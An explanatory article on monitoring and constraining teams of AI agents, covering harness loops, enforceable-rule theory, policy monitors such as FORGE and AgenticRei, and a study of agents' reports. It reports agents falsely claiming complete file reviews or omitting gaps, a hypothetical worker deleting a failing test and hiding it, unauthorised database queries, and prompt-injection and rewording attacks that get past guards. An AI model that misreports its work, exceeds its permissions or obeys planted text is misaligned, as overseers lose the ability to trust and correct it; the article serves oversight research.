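# Monitoring and steering a team of AI agents through enforced reporting and budget rules

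## Managers, workers and what a manager needs from them

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. For larger jobs, people now run several agents at once under a manager, which may be a person or another agent. The agents that carry out the tasks are its workers. The manager assigns work, monitors it and redirects it when it goes wrong. It rarely sees every step, so it has to rely on the workers to report what they do, keep to the budget and obey its messages.

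### How one agent works

A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns that text into action. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the harness as the core loop and execution logic of Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness builds a text input around the user's request and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to act, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the earlier text and sends it all to the model again. OpenAI explains that this repeats until the model's output contains no more tool calls.

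Anthropic's documentation for its agent developer kit includes an example in which its model, Claude, has to fix a bug in a login module. Claude requests a run of the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. Claude then reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, which pass. Its last output is plain text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

That run produced two accounts of the same work. The model's closing sentence is the worker's report, and the harness's list of tool calls and results is the action record. The two agree here, but the loop doesn't enforce this. If the last test run had failed, the model could still have produced the same sentence, and the harness would have passed it on.

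The loop also lets the harness enforce limits, because a tool call has no effect until the harness executes it, and the harness can refuse to execute it. Anthropic's kit can cap a run by number of turns or by dollars. Anthropic notes that without a cap, the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own. A cap of two turns would have ended the run above before the edit, regardless of what the model was going to request next. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the command-line version of Codex can run any model that sits behind a common interface, so one set of limits could cover workers from several companies.

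### From one agent to a team

The division between managers and workers is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers that share out work through a process like contract bidding. A machine with a task broadcasts an announcement stating who is eligible, what the task is, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle machines rank the announcements they have received and bid on the most attractive one. The announcing machine compares bids, awards the contract and becomes the manager, responsible for monitoring the task and processing the results. The winning bidder becomes the contractor. A contractor may split its task and award the parts to others, becoming a manager in turn, and the resulting sequence is now called a delegation chain.

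Smith's example was a map of vehicle traffic. Machines with processing power but no sensors sought data from sensor stations, and each station's bid listed its position and sensors. The manager chose stations based on those lists. Relying on the bids was reasonable in a network whose machines were designed to cooperate and ran procedures supplied by its users, but it is less clearly reasonable when another company trained the worker.

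The modern version of the problem comes from Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, who proposed an autonomous "Manager Agent" as a research challenge. Their manager breaks a goal into a graph of tasks, assigns the tasks to human and AI workers, monitors progress, revises the plan and keeps the client informed. Workers may join or leave at any time, and the manager cannot count on having trained with them. Masters and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable stochastic game, a model in which several decision makers act in a shared environment, each with an incomplete view of it and its own objective. The state at any moment is

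s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

where G is the task graph, W the available workers with their skills and cost rates, C all messages so far, X everything the team has produced and U the client's preferences. Each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ, observations Oᵢ and reward Rᵢ.

Several of the difficulties a manager faces are visible in these definitions. The manager sees the task graph and the messages but may not see detailed worker logs or the contents of what workers produce. To learn about a task it has to spend an action, Inspect, on that task. Another action, SendMessage, gives a worker guidance or new priorities, but all it changes is what the worker observes, and the worker's own policy settles what happens next. A worker's reward may differ from the manager's, so a worker can put its own task ahead of the team's goal. The model also has "hard constraints" that must always hold. Even these enter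 the manager's reward as large penalties for violation, so a violation remains possible. (In Masters and colleagues' first tests, managers running on OpenAI's GPT-5 struggled to reach goals, respect constraints and finish quickly all at once.)

Products have since added much of this. Willison (2026) wrote in March 2026 that coding agents widely support subagents, which are helper agents under a main one. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, still in beta in late 2026, a root agent manages a tree of other agents. OpenAI lists six additional tools for creating a subagent, queuing a message for one, assigning it more work, waiting for news, interrupting it, and listing all agents with their status. At most three subagents run at once unless the developer changes the setting, but there is no fixed limit on the total number created in a run or on the depth of the tree.

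Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a similar feature for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The feature is experimental and off by default. One session leads the team and starts "teammates", each a separate session with its own context. They coordinate through a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent.

Both products limit a team to one company's models, and in OpenAI's version all agents in a run share a single model. Teams that mix models from different companies need other software. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) surveys several such tools, including Conductor, which runs Claude Code and Codex agents side by side, and Vibe Kanban, which also supports Google's Gemini CLI and other agents. *TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which manager agents hire, reassign and retire workers over days of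 software development and can assign them different models.

### An example team

Suppose a small clinic wants a website for booking appointments. One manager has four workers, each running on a model from a different company. Worker A writes the server, B writes the pages patients see, C writes and runs the tests, and D researches the outside services the site will use. The team shares a $100 budget for model use, paid tools and any helpers the workers hire. Halfway through, with $50 spent, the manager replaces C with worker E, which runs on a model from a fifth company, to finish the tests.

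E starts with little context. In Anthropic's agent teams, for example, a new teammate receives the project's standing files and a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's earlier conversation. If the manager told C in passing never to test against real patient data, E does not have that instruction.

### Three conditions that a manager can test

Whether the manager can trust the team is hard to answer directly, but it can be tested as separate conditions on what the manager sees, what the team spends and what happens after a message is sent.

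The reporting condition is that the manager can see every action that matters. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions those are. For the clinic's site, a workable list would be changes to files, messages to anyone outside the team, payments, and the hiring of helpers. The test is to check the manager's view against a full list of such actions from a source other than the worker, and a single missing entry is a failure. The condition can fail even when the workers are honest. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running such teams, the event stream is not a full transcript of what the agents write to each other, and OpenAI warns that a completed "wait" action does not mean the subagent has finished its task. A manager that relies on the stream alone will have a wrong picture of the team's work, but developers can look up each subagent's history separately.

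The budget condition is that total spending never exceeds the limit. Write c_M(t) for what the manager has spent by time t, and cᵢ(t) for what worker i has spent, including on helpers of its own. For the clinic's team the condition reads

c_M(t) + Σᵢ cᵢ(t) ≤ 100 dollars, at every time t.

The sum includes spending by everyone who was ever on the team, so C's spending still counts after C has gone. The condition must hold at every time, so a team that halts at 104 dollars has failed, however promptly it halted.

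The steering condition is that a steering message (an instruction to a running worker to change, pause or stop its work) changes what the worker does next, within a stated delay. For example, if the manager tells B to stop using a certain calendar service, B's tool calls must stop going to that service by the end of the delay. A reply of "understood" does not satisfy the condition.

Some delay is unavoidable in practice. Teammates in Claude Code finish their current request or tool call before they shut down, which Anthropic lists as a known limitation. OpenAI's action for queuing a message does not start a new turn, so a message to an idle worker has no effect until something else starts one. A limit counted in tool calls can also allow a long delay. If a worker must respond "within one tool call" and that call is a two-hour test run, the delay can be two hours.

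These conditions apply regardless of why a worker breaks them. Suppose C deletes a failing test and doesn't report it. The run may have been so long that the deletion had dropped out of the text the harness sends to the model, and C left it out by mistake. C's training may have rewarded passing tests, and reporting "all tests pass" serves that goal better than giving the full story. Masters and colleagues allow for this kind of self-interested worker. Or C may be hiding the deletion on purpose. In each case, the manager misses the deletion and the clinic gets the same untested code. Ordinary lapses are common enough that Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on them.

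A manager has to check more thoroughly for deception than for error. Where an error falls has nothing to do with the manager's checks, but a deceptive worker would put the omission where it expects no check.

### The same rule in a prompt and in the harness

A manager can get a worker to respect a rule by telling it the rule, or by having software apply the rule regardless of what the worker does. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the manual page for teams in Codex, has sample files that show both. One of them sets up an agent that looks things up in technical documentation. Cut down to the two lines that matter here, it reads:

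```
developer_instructions = "Do not make code changes."
sandbox_mode = "read-only"
```

The first line becomes part of the text that the model receives. It relies on voluntary compliance, meaning that it works only if the worker follows it, and it can't stop a tool call that changes a file. The second line configures the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the harness runs the worker's commands, so that any call that would change a file fails. This is an enforced rule, one that software outside the worker's control applies whatever the worker does.

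Another sample file on the same page restricts the agent only through its instructions. The instructions for an agent that debugs in a web browser include "Do not edit application code", but its sandbox lets it write to the project folder. This is probably because the agent needs to save screenshots and other evidence, and a sandbox that can only allow or block writing to the whole folder cannot separate those files from the application's code.

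A worker may voluntarily follow a rule in its prompt every time for months, but a manager needs evidence about that worker to rely on it. On the clinic's team, that means evidence about four models from four makers, and the evidence about C loses its value when E replaces it. For an enforced rule, the manager needs evidence about the harness instead, which stays valid after the replacement as long as E runs inside the same harness.

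It also takes work to find out what the harness does, because a control may do less than its name suggests. In March 2026 Osmani recommended a feature of Claude Code's agent teams in which a worker writes a plan and the lead approves or rejects it before the worker writes any code. In the version that Anthropic documented in autumn 2026, Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead's review. The worker's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. Similarly, when Codex creates a subagent, it reapplies the parent session's settings even where the subagent's own file says otherwise, so a person who loosened the sandbox earlier in the day may have loosened it for the "read-only" agent too.

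Each of the three conditions can rest on either kind of rule, and current products mix them. The central program in Lyu and colleagues' system holds each project to a spending limit over a rolling 24 hours. It spaces out the agents' runs when money is short and suspends work when the money is gone, without needing any worker's agreement. Claude Code offers one way of each kind to stop a worker. The lead can send a shutdown request, which the teammate may reject with an explanation, and the user can stop the same teammate by selecting it on screen and pressing a key.

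Reporting can be only partly enforced. Codex has an experimental mode that gives each row of a table to its own worker, which must file its result through a specific tool call exactly once. The harness cannot force a worker to file a result, but it marks the row with an error if the worker exits without filing one. The developer can also prescribe the fields of the result, such as a file path, a risk and a summary. Claude Code goes a little further by letting a team run its own check whenever a worker marks a task as complete, and block the completion if the check fails. Osmani suggests running the project's tests at that point. On the clinic's team, this would stop C from declaring the work finished while a test fails, but C could still delete the test first and leave the deletion out of the summary.

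## Which rules software can enforce on a worker

A harness can stop a worker from writing to a folder, but it can't make a worker write an honest summary. Long before language models, computer scientists studying programs that monitor other programs worked out which kinds of rules a monitor can enforce. Their results apply to workers too, because they depend only on the steps the monitored program takes, not on how it works inside. A worker's steps are its tool calls.

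### Safety and liveness

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system security kernels work this way. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it has no information about what the program might have done otherwise. It also has none about future steps, and if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

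Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Write P for the set of runs that a rule allows, σ for any run and σ[..i] for its first i steps. P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P.

If a monitor can enforce a rule by halting the program, every run that breaks the rule contains a step that breaks it irreversibly, and the monitor halts the program just before that step. For example, a rule might forbid any worker on the clinic's website from emailing an outsider after opening a patient's record. The harness only has to track whether each worker has opened a record and, once a worker has, block that worker's emails to outsiders.

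A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "D reports which calendar services it compared". D could still report on its next step no matter how long it has gone without reporting, so the harness can never conclude that D has broken the rule. Halting D wouldn't help, since a halted worker reports nothing. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the goods, but the seller can still do nothing and never deliver them.

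Rules against leaking information fail for a different reason. B's public pages reveal something about a patient if different records would have led to different pages, and a single run can't show whether they would have. The harness can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as barring a worker that has read patient records from publishing anything. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless pages.

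There are even some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's method assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that every relevant step passes through the monitor, and that the program can't tamper with it. The first assumption fails for a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program at the limit.

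### Actions that the harness can only observe

Basin, Jugé and colleagues generalized the clock problem in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. They compared two rules in a system where time passes in ticks, which the monitor can count but not prevent. One rule bars logins for three ticks after a failure, and the monitor can enforce it by refusing logins during that time. The other requires a delivery within three ticks of every request, and the monitor can't enforce it. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the system is still within the rule, so the monitor has no grounds to step in, and it can't prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the rule.

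A manager will want some rules that the harness can enforce and some that it can't. If the clinic's manager tells B to drop a calendar service, the harness can enforce "no new calls to that service from 30 seconds after the message" by refusing the calls, but it can't enforce "a replacement works within an hour".

The control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham had found the general condition in the 1980s, in their work on supervisors for systems such as production lines. Let L be the set of event sequences the system can produce without supervision, and K the sequences that the rule allows. K̄ is the set of all opening segments of sequences in K, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, which the supervisor can't prevent. K is *controllable* if

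K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

In words, any sequence that is within the rule must stay within it after any uncontrollable event that could really come next. If some uncontrollable event can break the rule, no supervisor can hold the system to exactly that rule, because a supervisor can only disable controllable events and can't force an event to happen. Basin and colleagues include a condition of the same form in their definition of an enforceable rule, with the observable-only actions in place of Σᵤ.

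The delivery rule fails this test because the fourth tick is uncontrollable. A designer can look for a stricter rule that passes, but the only one here is to block the requests themselves. That ensures no request goes undelivered, while also preventing all deliveries.

It can be hard to tell by eye whether software can enforce a given rule. Basin and colleagues proved that a program can decide this for any rule that a finite-state machine can express, although doing so may take a lot of computation. They also proved that no program can decide it for every rule that needs a particular kind of unbounded memory. An example of such a rule is "after a failure, undo every earlier action in reverse order".

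### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A harness can do more than halt a worker. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can also suppress a single action while the program carries on, or insert an action of their own. A harness suppresses an action when it refuses a tool call and returns an error. A monitor that can hold an action back and insert it later can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. Schneider had argued that letting a monitor notify the program of a violation, instead of always halting it, would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

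Suppose the clinic wants every payment to be followed by an entry in its accounts. This rule isn't a safety property, because a missing entry could still be added later. But the harness can enforce it by holding D's payment until D submits the entry, then letting both go through together. If D never submits the entry, the payment never happens, so the clinic's books are correct either way.

This works only if D can carry on without the result of the held call. If the entry needs the vendor's confirmation number, D can't write it until the payment goes through, but the payment is held until D writes the entry. Insertion is also limited because the harness can insert only what it can produce itself. When C deletes a test, the harness can log that C deleted it, but it can't supply C's reason.

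### A worked example: a report every five tool calls

Suppose the manager wants a report from each worker at least every five tool calls. The harness gives the worker a tool called `file_report` and keeps a count n of the other calls since the last report:

```
n = 0
for each tool call the worker requests:
    if it is file_report:  run it, then set n = 0
    else if n < 5:         set n = n + 1, then run it
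    else:                  refuse it and ask for a report
```

The count n starts at zero and rises by one at a time, only when it is below five, so it never exceeds five. This holds for any model, even a careless or hostile one. The rule also meets the controllability condition, because only a tool call can raise n and the harness can refuse any tool call.

The guarantee depends on small choices in the code. The worker must be able to file a report when n is five, or it would be stuck. The harness has to raise n before it runs each call, because if it counted only finished calls, a worker could request eight at once and get all eight. If each agent had its own counter, a worker and its three helpers could make 20 calls between them before any of them had to report. A shared counter keeps the total at five, but one busy helper can then hold up the others.

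Suppose C makes five calls to edit four test files and run the test suite. Its sixth call would delete a failing test, and the harness refuses it until C reports. C files a report that reads "still working on the tests", which resets n to zero, and the deletion goes through on the next attempt. C's next report may not mention the deletion. The rule guarantees how often C reports, but not that the reports are true or complete. The harness could reject any report that doesn't list every call since the last one, but to check this it would need its own complete record of the calls, which would make C's list redundant.

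C might also never report. If it makes three calls and then goes idle, the harness has nothing to refuse, and the three calls stay unreported. Blocking completion until C reports helps only if C is trying to finish. A rule requiring a report every ten minutes has the same problem, because the harness can refuse all other calls once a report is overdue but can't make C report.

### Preventing a violation or punishing it

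When the harness can't prevent a violation, the manager may still be able to penalise it. Researchers on multi-agent systems, who study software agents with different owners, call prevention *regimentation* and contrast it with sanctions. Electronic institutions, online marketplaces modelled on places such as auction houses, relied heavily on regimentation. Each trading agent communicated through a mediator program that passed on only the messages the institution allowed at that stage, so a bid made after closing never reached the auctioneer. Under a sanction, the agent can make the late bid but is then fined, loses standing or faces exclusion.

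Unlike prevention, a sanction works only if the worker, or whoever runs it, has something to lose and takes that into account, and if the manager catches enough violations for the penalty to matter. Once the manager has replaced C with E, it has little left to threaten C with. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a policy language, AOPL-P, that lets agents weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the value of their goal. In high-stakes situations, these agents may deliberately choose a plan that breaks the rule. A manager might sometimes want that. If D discovers that a vendor is leaking patient data, it would be better for D to break a rule against unapproved emails than to wait for approval. But the manager then relies on D to judge when the stakes are high enough.

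Sometimes a manager can only sanction a worker for breaking a rule, because it has no way to block the action beforehand. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares checking each action before it runs with checking logs afterwards. Checking logs can only detect violations, but it is all an organisation can do when the agent runs on someone else's service and that service shares logs but provides no way to intercept calls. A manager that rents workers from several companies may well be in this position with some of them.

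### Rules over sequences of actions

The ordinary way to restrict a program is to list the actions it may take. Kaptein and colleagues argue that such lists can't express what organisations most want to prevent. Reading a database is harmless and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one and then the other may have leaked the data. They therefore define a rule as a function over the agent's whole path:

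π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ the steps it has taken so far, s* the action it proposes, and Σ a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the rule. A list of permitted tools is the special case that uses only A and the type of s*. An instruction in the prompt doesn't fit this form because it doesn't evaluate the proposed action.

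The five-call rule fits this form, with a probability of zero for the first five calls and one for the sixth. The harness can check n instead of rereading the path each time. Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical rules to reduce to a few such running values. The shared record Σ covers rules that can't be checked from a single agent's path. For example, a bank might separate its advisory agents from its trading agents, and Σ would show which confidential deals each agent has had access to.

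To combine several rules, Kaptein and colleagues compute the probability that an action violates at least one of them, v = 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ), where πⱼ is the probability that it violates rule j. With many rules, this can block harmless actions. If 20 rules each return 0.05 for a harmless action, v is about 0.64, and a system that blocks at 0.5 would block it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that nobody has the labelled data needed to make the numbers real probabilities. The software they describe, made by the company Kyvvu, treats the numbers as severity scores.

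The paper reports no experiments. It also assumes that agents don't study the rules and plan around them. Kaptein and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile, and a manager with workers from unfamiliar makers shouldn't rely on it. Agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step, so a manager would need to know which code makes that call. If the worker's own code makes it and the worker can edit that code, the arrangement is voluntary compliance by Kaptein and colleagues' definition.

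Other products use the word "policy" for both enforced rules and instructions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system for IBM's CUGA agent. Its Intent Guard ends a run when the user's request matches a forbidden one, and its Tool Approval pauses the run before a sensitive tool call until a person confirms. But its Playbook and Tool Guide only add text to the model's input.

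With the policy system on, the success rate of CUGA running GPT-4.1 rose from 70% to 96% on 27 customer-care tasks, and from 28.5% to 66.2% on 26 back-office tasks. Using a separate test that added policies in stages, Shlomov and colleagues attribute part of the gain to warnings about unreliable services and to step-by-step instructions. The results are good evidence that well-placed instructions help agents finish their work, but they show little about enforcement because they count completed tasks rather than broken rules.

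In their demonstration, the Intent Guard stops a request to delete every contact in a customer database. They then suppose that an attacker gets past the guard by rewording the request. In that case, Tool Approval pauses the run before the resulting code can delete a database. The guard matches requests by keywords and similarity of meaning, so its decision depends on the wording. Tool Approval depends on which tool the code calls, and rewording the request doesn't change that.

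### Rules that follow information between workers

Suppose A, while testing the clinic's server, sends D a note on the booking format that happens to include a real patient's name. D then pastes the note into an email to a vendor. D has never opened a patient record, so a rule based only on D's own actions would allow the email.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for cases like this. FORGE keeps a graph of every message, tool call and tool result across all the agents, with a link from each event to any later event it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from known ones. One rule states that an event carries a secret if it depends on an event that does, so the label passes from the patient record to A's note and on to D's email. Another blocks any outside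 message that both carries a secret and depends on untrusted input, such as a web page D has read:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE can also tie an approval to one session of one agent. In MALADE, a team of five agents that assesses drug side effects, an agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it, and all 15 answers with FORGE were still correct. Blocked agents had to get approval and try again, which raised the average time per trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. Each new session needs fresh approval, so a rule like this on the clinic's team would stop E from inheriting a permission that the manager gave to C.

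Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated customer service, where agents had the company's rules in their prompts throughout. Enforcing the rules raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can correct its mistake, so enforcement can help a worker do its job. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate fell from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks.

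The drawbacks are clearest on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in tool results to redirect an agent. Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on a GPT-4o agent and, in every case, repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Allowing only tools that fit the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
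| FORGE, checking each action's origin and target | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strictest policy cut attacks the most but also prevented more than half of the ordinary work. Schneider's analysis predicts this loss, because no monitor can enforce "no leaks" exactly. FORGE instead enforces a stricter rule that also blocks harmless actions. FORGE treats everything a model writes as depending on everything in its history, so one untrusted page can taint all of an agent's later work.

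FORGE guarantees that an action the rules forbid never runs, but only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph is accurate. An agent whose code opens a raw network connection bypasses FORGE. If a monitored function starts several tasks at once, the graph may lack some of their messages when FORGE makes a decision. The attacks that still took effect on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final written answer, which is what a manager would receive as the worker's report. FORGE didn't check that answer in these tests.

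### Duties as well as prohibitions

All the rules so far permit or forbid actions. Organisations also impose duties, and Joshi and colleagues designed a system called AgenticRei to express them. Its language is *deontic*, meaning that it deals with what agents may do (permissions), must not do (prohibitions) and must do (obligations). It also has dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation.

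In one AgenticRei example, an agent may install software on a company's machines but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei intercepts the installation, allows it, adds the duty to notify to the result the agent receives, and registers a deadline. If the deadline passes, it alerts someone. In a longer example, a payments agent may make large transfers only with approval from a named authority. Each transfer must be reported to the US Treasury's financial crimes office within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt class. A manager can also write rules that rank other rules, for example to state that an approved exception overrides a general ban, instead of relying on the order in which the software reads them.

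Rules can also apply to whole categories, and the system works out what belongs to each. If the clinic banned reading health information, the ban would cover a new type of record as soon as someone classified it as health information, with no change to the rule.

An obligation in AgenticRei is still a liveness property, or a deadline in clock time. Joshi and colleagues say the software guarantees only that it issues the obligation, and they use deadlines and later audits to track whether the agent fulfils it. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee can turn the duty into a gate, for example by refusing further installations until the notification has gone out. This works like the five-call rule, and an agent that never tries to install anything else can still ignore the duty.

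Joshi and colleagues tested a prototype on worked examples like these, and each decision took under 10 milliseconds. They did not test how often real agents fulfil their obligations, and the prototype only simulates credential checks. They also leave open what should count as proof that an agent has fulfilled an obligation. They suggest a signed receipt from the recipient, so that the security office, rather than the agent, confirms that the notification arrived.

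### Actions hidden inside a single step

Coding workers routinely write a script and run it with one tool call. Under the five-call rule, a script that edits 200 files counts as one call. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems, since a rule that checks steps can't detect a violation within a single step. Schneider warned in 2000 that a rule against sending messages holds only if its designer has identified every way of sending one. A worker that can write code can create new ways to send them.

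CUGA's Tool Approval deals with part of this by scanning a worker's code for calls to sensitive tools before running it. The scan should catch calls written openly in the code, but it could miss a command that the code assembles while running. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running scripts in a sandbox that treats each request to the operating system as a separate step, though they describe connecting such a sandbox to a policy system as an unsolved engineering problem. It would be simpler to stop risky workers from running code at all, but that would rule out most of the clinic's team.

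A drawback of monitoring at the operating system level is that the rules are written in terms of files and network addresses, and Schneider observed that such rules often only approximate what people want. A sandbox can stop every write to the test folder, however C's script attempts it, but it can't distinguish C deleting a failing test to hide a fault from C deleting one that the manager asked it to remove.

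## What workers report when reporting is left to them

The harness on the clinic's team can make C file a report every five tool calls, but C still decides what to write in it. Researchers check the accuracy of such reports by comparing agents' accounts of their work with logs of what the agents did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using tasks the agents could finish, tools that worked, and prompts that didn't encourage them to mislead anyone.

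### Five file reviews

In each of the five tasks in the test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent has to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. Two folders hold documents, one a software team's backlog (519 files) and the other a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files). The other three hold code for a billing service, a payments service and a company's cloud infrastructure, with 100 to 221 files each. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. In the prompts, they asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

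Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each folder was small enough for any of the proprietary models to take in all at once, so a lack of room doesn't explain why they left files unread. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

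To measure what an agent had read, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file, then searched for them in the results of tool calls made by the agent and any helpers. A file counted as touched if even one of these lines turned up. This errs in the agent's favour, since it may have seen only one line of a long file. The search used plain text matching, without a model as judge.

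In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each of these agents' final message and saved brief with the list of untouched files. It classified 409 of the agents as explicitly claiming a complete review and 213 as not mentioning the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, and the two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The other 152 agents reported that they hadn't covered everything. In the paper's most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

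The models differed more in how they misled than in whether they did. The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim | Omission | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
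| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

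### False claims and omissions

A report contains a false claim if the action record contradicts something it states. A report can also omit something the manager needed to know, even if every sentence in it is true. In one review of the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of them.

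A manager can check a claim in a worker's report against the few relevant log entries, if the harness keeps a log. To find an omission, the manager needs a full list of what the report should have covered.

Omissions are also easier to dispute than false claims. A competent reviewer seldom opens every file, and someone who reads that an agent "reviewed the service" may not assume it opened them all. The paper doesn't print the task prompts, so outsiders can't judge how clearly agents were told to read every file. This objection to the omission count is fair, but it is much weaker against the false claims, because the judge used that label only when an agent said it had read files in full and had left at least one of them unopened.

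If the omissions don't count, the share of incomplete runs that are misleading falls from 80.4% to 52.8%, and the ranking of the models changes. Grok-4.6 drops from 75.6% to 9.8%, by far the lowest of the twelve, while Claude Opus 5 stays at 59.0%. A manager choosing workers by their honesty would first have to decide how much the omissions matter compared with the other failures.

Another objection is that a model judged the reports. Smyth and colleagues had the same model judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was a false claim or an omission. The judge is consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges. The finding that two thirds of the reviews were incomplete doesn't depend on the judge.

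A false claim can be an honest mistake. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the agent's own judgment when it makes the claim. If a test fails and the agent reports that all tests passed, the log proves that the report is wrong. To show that it is dishonest, a tester also needs evidence of what the agent believed, such as reasoning text from the same run that reads "one test failed". Without such evidence, Xiao and colleagues call the case inconclusive. Their definition doesn't cover omissions.

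The right fix depends on why the agent reported success after a failed test. If the harness dropped the failed test from the model's input, the agent may have honestly reported a mistaken belief, and the harness needs fixing. If the agent's reasoning went wrong just before it reported success, changing how the harness handles context won't help much.

### What the false claims concealed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. So the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that reveal it, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

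When a worker admits that its work is incomplete, the manager can follow up. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A manager can then send another worker to read those 113, which it would have no reason to do if the first worker had falsely claimed full coverage.

Comparing a report with a log would not catch every false claim. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had opened the file, but not whether it had checked the argument as written.

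### Reviews shared with helpers

Workers on a team can delegate to subagents, so Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment on delegation. They told agents either to use subagents for substantial parts of the review or to do all the work themselves. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI did each task 20 times under each instruction, for 1,200 runs.

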